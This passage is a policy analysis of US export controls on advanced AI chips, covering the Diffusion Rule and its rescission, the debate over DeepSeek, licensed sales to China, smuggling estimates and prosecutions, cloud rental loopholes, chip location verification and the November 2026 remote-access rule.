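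The rule was also the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption meant that developers needed no licence to export a model no better than one anyone could download, and that the threshold for control would rise as open models improved. Companies from the United States and its allies could still store controlled weights abroad if they met the security conditions, but most other companies would be refused the weights.

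### The closest approach to compute governance

Unlike the earlier rules, the Diffusion Rule offered most of the world chips in exchange for security. It also combined the three uses of compute that Sastry and colleagues had described: the site reports gave visibility, the caps allocated chips, and BIS could enforce its conditions by withdrawing a company's status.

Sam Winter-Levy's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) traced the bargain to the licences that the UAE had needed since 2023. After months of negotiation, the Emirati company G42 got Nvidia chips in exchange for selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner. Officials liked the result but thought the method too slow to repeat country by country, so they wrote standard terms.

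Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, described the rule as using compute as a "strategic leverage point" to shape how AI spreads. The rule was meant to promote American technology as well as protect it. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". The rule's conditions guarded chips and model weights against theft and misuse. They could have supported a requirement that developers test models for dangerous abilities before using them, but the rule didn't include one.

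### Supporters, opponents and the middle group

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was among the rule's strongest supporters. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it asked for the limit of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, to be lowered because smugglers could place repeated orders just under it. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and more chips for middle-group countries that secured their data centres and agreed to prevent smuggling. Winter-Levy thought the rule's conceptual basis was largely sound, but called the rule complex, full of carve-outs and dependent on a competent bureaucracy.

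Nvidia and the cloud provider Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both had a commercial interest in avoiding lost sales, just as Anthropic had one in holding back rivals, but they also argued that countries facing caps and paperwork would turn to Huawei and Alibaba. Biden's officials answered that China could not fill the orders, since Huawei did not seem to have equipped any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips. On the evidence of 2025, the officials were right. Jeffrey Kessler, the next head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for China. But Winter-Levy conceded that the officials' argument would weaken over time, because American leverage would shrink as Chinese production grew.

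The diplomatic objection was harder to answer. The middle group included India and 19 members of NATO. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern on the day of the announcement about limits on some member states, which share a single market with countries that faced none. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a CSIS paper, described how a simple line around China had become a "sweeping, interventionist framework" and warned of strategic drift. The caps would have had little effect on most countries, since few planned data centres on that scale, but being ranked below countries such as Belgium was still a grievance.

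### DeepSeek as a disputed test

A week after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released the month before. Allen explained in testimony to Congress that V3's well-known cost of $5.576 million came from multiplying 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s by an estimated $2 an hour. That figure covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. Nvidia's shares still fell by about 17%, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

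Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI. Engineers who can always add more chips feel little pressure to use them well, but DeepSeek's engineers had to find efficient methods. On this argument, once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have the efficient methods as well.

Supporters of the controls responded first by pointing to the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In *The Rise of DeepSeek*, Heim (2025) wrote that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's work. V3 could therefore hardly show that real restrictions fail. He added that hardware controls act slowly, because a company keeps the chips it has and feels the shortage only when it needs to replace or add to them.

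In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Heim argued that DeepSeek was a reason to tighten controls. If BIS had closed the H800 gap sooner, they wrote, the company would have had to train on H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance. They also questioned whether a shortage of chips leads to more invention. They noted that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months for 12 years, mostly without any embargo, and argued that poorly funded start-ups would lead the field if having few chips were an advantage.

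Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's low cost fit the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier, so a cost one-eighth of theirs would have been normal (4 × 2 = 8). He cited reports that DeepSeek owned some 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He argued that the controls were meant to keep China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful systems to need in 2026 or 2027, not to stop purchases of the size DeepSeek had reportedly made.

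Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and his argument is hard to reconcile with another that supporters of the controls used. He wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies. Yet Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint and thought Chinese laboratories might need up to four times as much compute for equal results. Both arguments can hold only if the shortage was just beginning to affect DeepSeek, which is roughly Heim's view. On that view, V3 is a poor test of whether the controls worked, failed or helped China by creating scarcity, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the controls had let through.

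### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Later evidence is more about quantity than quality. The Anthropic comment cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, which found that American laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold a year since late 2021 and Chinese ones about threefold. Over three years, that difference widens a gap by a factor of 4.6. Anthropic credited the controls for the slower Chinese growth, but the slowdown began almost a year before the first controls and two years before the ones Heim counts as real, so something else must explain at least the early part.

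Comparisons of total computing power also suggest that the United States was ahead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, though its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose their systems. China's own production did not fill the gap. Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 chips for Huawei is about what a single large American data centre holds. The chips were also weaker. By Anthropic's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China, since TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of export-controlled dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, that ended up with the company.

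Chinese companies have given different accounts of how much the controls hurt them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi that he was less worried about the controls than before and promised more than 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Ren had reason to play down the controls, because Huawei sells chips and he wanted to reassure Xi. DeepSeek, which buys chips, wrote in its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek's account deserves more weight because it makes the company's own product look worse.

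The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In early 2025 Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind comparable American models, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models still trailed by some months. Efficient methods partly explain this, as do chips that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. Heim had expected the controls mainly to limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve and how many experiments it can run. The evidence so far fits that expectation, as the controls seem to have limited the amount of AI China can run more than the ability of its best models.

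### The rescission

Two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Two weeks earlier, some members of Congress had asked for the rule to be withdrawn or fundamentally changed, in a letter published by Rep. McCormick's office (2025). Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore the rule immediately. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, at some later date, a replacement rule.

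On the same day it issued three guidance documents:

- A warning about advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. US law forbids dealing in goods that someone has made or moved in violation of export controls, and BIS thought it likely that these chips fell under that ban. The first version of the announcement said flatly that using Ascend chips anywhere broke the law. BIS soon softened it, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes the updated release.
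- A warning about what could follow if companies let others use American chips to train or run Chinese AI models.
- Advice to exporters on spotting diversion.

These documents dealt with evasion, one of the problems that prompted the Diffusion Rule, but contained no caps and no offer of chips in exchange for security.

The government's stated aim changed along with its policy instrument. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI abroad, and the government launched it that October. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, it would support "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Both administrations wanted other countries to build on American technology, but Biden's required buyers to meet security conditions to get access, whereas Trump's included security measures in the packages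 it promoted.

### Selling to China again

US policy towards China changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. By July the administration had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from these sales. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

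In December 2025 Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a far stronger chip. It has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP of 15,832, more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule presumed that licences would be denied. In January 2026 BIS replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, and the H200 is below both limits. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would harm America.

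Selling H200s in China required Chinese import licences as well as American export licences. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had American licences but that deliveries were negligible. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese import licences granted case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. On the American side, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

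Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At the price implied by Anthropic's figure for the H100, that is about 100,000 chips, or twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country in three years. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. New American chip rules had come out the day before, but she gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

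## Smuggling, rented chips and the problem of enforcement

Licensed sales are only one way for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips. Smugglers break US law by buying chips in a country where the seller needs no licence and taking them to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres over a network, which was generally legal until November 2026. The early rules did not deal well with either practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted customers off cloud services. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of these things.

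### Resellers and front companies

Some users buy chips from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and some from small resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. A seller who sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers.

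*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described two schemes that could move chips in large numbers. In one, many shell companies place small orders with distributors. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company with real customers, buy in bulk from Nvidia or a server builder, and send a large share of the chips on to China. The second scheme faces stricter vetting but is cheaper to run. Grunewald and Aird guessed that smuggling costs would reduce the computing power bought per dollar by about 3% with a cloud company, compared with 20% with shell companies.

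Sastry and colleagues listed detectability among the advantages of compute as a way to govern AI. A finished cluster is detectable because it draws megawatts of power, but a single server in a crate is easy to hide.

### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Grunewald and Aird made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published another in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), and Epoch AI published one in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

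| Source | What it estimates | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | Controlled chips reaching China in 2023 | hundreds | 25 to 5,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird | Chips that smugglers could move in 2025 if they tried to do it on a large scale | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

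The 2023 forecast, which assumed no new countermeasures, gave only a 20% chance that more than 25,000 chips would be smuggled in 2025. If CNAS is right, smugglers moved several times that number in 2024.

CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and records the spread of the results. The inputs came largely from six news outlets' reporting on smuggling. At the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40%. Separately, CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

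Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, counts as more than two H100s. It combined two estimates. For the first, it listed alleged diversions totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and scaled them up for cases nobody had found. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

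The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators detect. Without any discount for false claims, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would mean a total of 375,000 if they found 80% of cases, and 3 million if they found 10%. Epoch AI considered detection rates across that whole range plausible, with a median of 25%.

The rough agreement between CNAS and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS. Two alleged cases, involving Super Micro employees and the cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about 90% of the diversions on Epoch AI's list. The model allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have reached China, but the low end of its range is still nearly three times the roughly 100,000 chips that Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

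### Prosecutions and Nvidia's denials

Court records support smaller numbers. Epoch AI's list includes a plea deal in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia. On October 1, 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business, who is charged with sending more than $300 million of servers to China by similar routes. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) summarise both cases in *5G CATS* and note that investigators had to reconstruct the shipments from paperwork months or years later.

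The largest case is a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, and that $510 million worth of those reached China in April and May 2025. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment also describes how the accused allegedly set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

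Nvidia publicly dismissed claims of chip smuggling that same spring. In an April 2025 post asking for a tighter Diffusion Rule, Anthropic had mentioned smugglers who hid processors in fake pregnancy bumps and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales", and in May Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Anthropic's anecdotes were poor evidence of the scale of smuggling, and both companies had money at stake. But if the Super Micro indictment is accurate, servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars were entering China when Huang made that statement.

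### Renting instead of buying

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Data centres could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The headquarters test of October 2023 did not change this because it covered only purchases.

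ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used this freedom in Norway. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company's Singapore subsidiary rented the chips from Nscale, a British cloud company, and accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The smuggling estimates count only chips that physically enter China, so they exclude these rentals.

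Rental has one advantage for governing AI through compute, which is that the provider keeps the chips and can cut a customer off. The chips therefore remain excludable in the sense Sastry and colleagues meant. In 2023 Janet Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers check who their large customers are, much as banks do. In Ansari's description, the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, or about 94 million H100 hours, a provider might issue its first warning at 47 million hours.

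A customer can evade this by splitting the work across several providers, none of which sees the total. Providers can also try to recognise training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work.

The chip rules first required customer checks in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of licences to sell H200s to China. According to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), Nvidia set its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota in November.

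### Budgets, inspections and a chip registry

Researchers have asked for more enforcement money since at least 2023, when Grunewald and Aird suggested giving BIS about $50 million more a year. CNAS later estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS spent about $55 million a year on enforcing all its export controls, out of a total budget of $191 million. The Trump administration has requested a budget of $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald still consider too little. They want BIS to accredit private auditors who could do some of the checking.

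BIS could audit controlled chips abroad if a registry recorded each chip's serial number and current owner. It could then pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips routinely, so this need not disrupt them much. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. The registry would be hardest to maintain when owners resell chips abroad, because BIS would need help from foreign resellers and governments. Embassy staff would also have to recognise counterfeit chips carrying genuine serial numbers.

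### Location verification

A chip could also help prove its location. Advanced AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key with which they can sign messages. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip.

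If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. Even from Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 20 milliseconds. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be in China or may just have a slow connection.

Network delays vary, so the server has to allow some slack. If replies from an approved site take between 5 and 15 milliseconds, the server has to accept any reply that arrives within 15, and an operator with an unusually direct line could use the 10 milliseconds of slack to hide an extra 1,000 kilometres of cable. Rajaraman and colleagues proposed reducing the slack by putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, which keeps the owner's computers out of the measurement. They have not built the device, but in their simulations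 it cut the slack from about 39 milliseconds with ordinary 5G, enough to hide some 3,900 kilometres, to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres.

Simple versions are closer to use. Developers have made a working prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is building location checks into software for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' internal software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By Anthropic's figures for the H100, $12.5 million would buy only about 530 chips. But the method cannot locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, and it fails if someone takes over the servers.

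Nvidia's software is also optional, and operators can disable or remove it. CNAS proposed that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of importing the chips, so that a missed report would be a warning sign. The Chip Security Act would go further and compel the Commerce Secretary to require location verification for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

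Nvidia's main objection, made by its security chief, David Reber, in August 2025, is that back doors and kill switches give hackers and hostile states a way in. This objection applies far more to a chip that someone can switch off remotely than to one that only answers a timing signal. Rajaraman and colleagues propose the more intrusive kind, which can compute only while it holds a short-lived permit, renewed after each successful check. They accept that about one in a thousand legitimate checks will fail, so a failure only pauses the chip until the next successful check. But losing the radio link also stops the chip, so anyone able to jam the signal could halt a lawful data centre.

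A timing check shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is being used for, so it intrudes only modestly on privacy. A registry linked to those checks would reveal more, since Washington could see how much compute each foreign company owns. Some customers may not trust American assurances about either. In July 2025, when Congress was already discussing tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Buyers elsewhere might also prefer chips that do not report to a server in another country.

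### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case involves both rental and alleged smuggling. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts New York Times reporting on the case. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, a few weeks after the headquarters test came out and four days after a new Singapore company became its owner. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars, with the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its main customer, and bought chips without a licence because on paper it was a Singaporean company.

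BIS's old advice allowed Megaspeed to rent those chips to Alibaba. The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips to China, much as in the cloud-company scheme that Grunewald and Aird had described. Epoch AI cites a report that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 doesn't prove that the chips went to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

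On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips were possibly being smuggled into China. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held responsible for whom his customers sold to. Newsweek reported that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. McGuire nevertheless sees "a massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia.

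Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but Huang did not give a number. There is also no official public count of how many of those chips then went to China. Without those figures, Epoch AI's second-largest case could involve anywhere from zero to more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. House Democrats are also seeking records on how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). On November 23, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, three of them with Megaspeed in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026).

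### The rule of November 2026

A week before those listings, the government had acted on both routes at once. The rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

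- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.
- Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an unapproved customer's advanced design is not a controlled AI chip.

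The rule also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It did not set national caps, which the Diffusion Rule had used to address diversion.

The rental limit equals about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP, so a company renting just under the limit at one site could complete such a run in about five months. It could also rent at several sites, but BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. The limit is therefore better at preventing large training runs, which need fast links between chips, than at restricting the use of finished models, since a company can divide that work among unconnected sites. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway come to about 72 million TPP, six times the limit. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have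 until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The factory checks tighten BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which treats certain advanced chips as controlled unless the designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise. McGuire writes that the government had not been fully enforcing those restrictions, which were meant to stop Chinese shell companies from getting TSMC and Samsung to make AI chips for them.

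The researchers had suggested much of this three years earlier. In October 2023 Grunewald and Aird proposed licences for important third countries and named ten likely transit points, including four of the five that BIS has now added. India and the Philippines were also on their list but are not among the five. The new requirement lets BIS make location checks a condition of licences for Southeast Asia, as CNAS proposed. But the rental limit still depends on what exporters know about the final customer, and McGuire points out that American controls still do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

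As of December 5, 2026, McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that an administration could not simply lift them. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban the export of all ASML immersion lithography machines to China.
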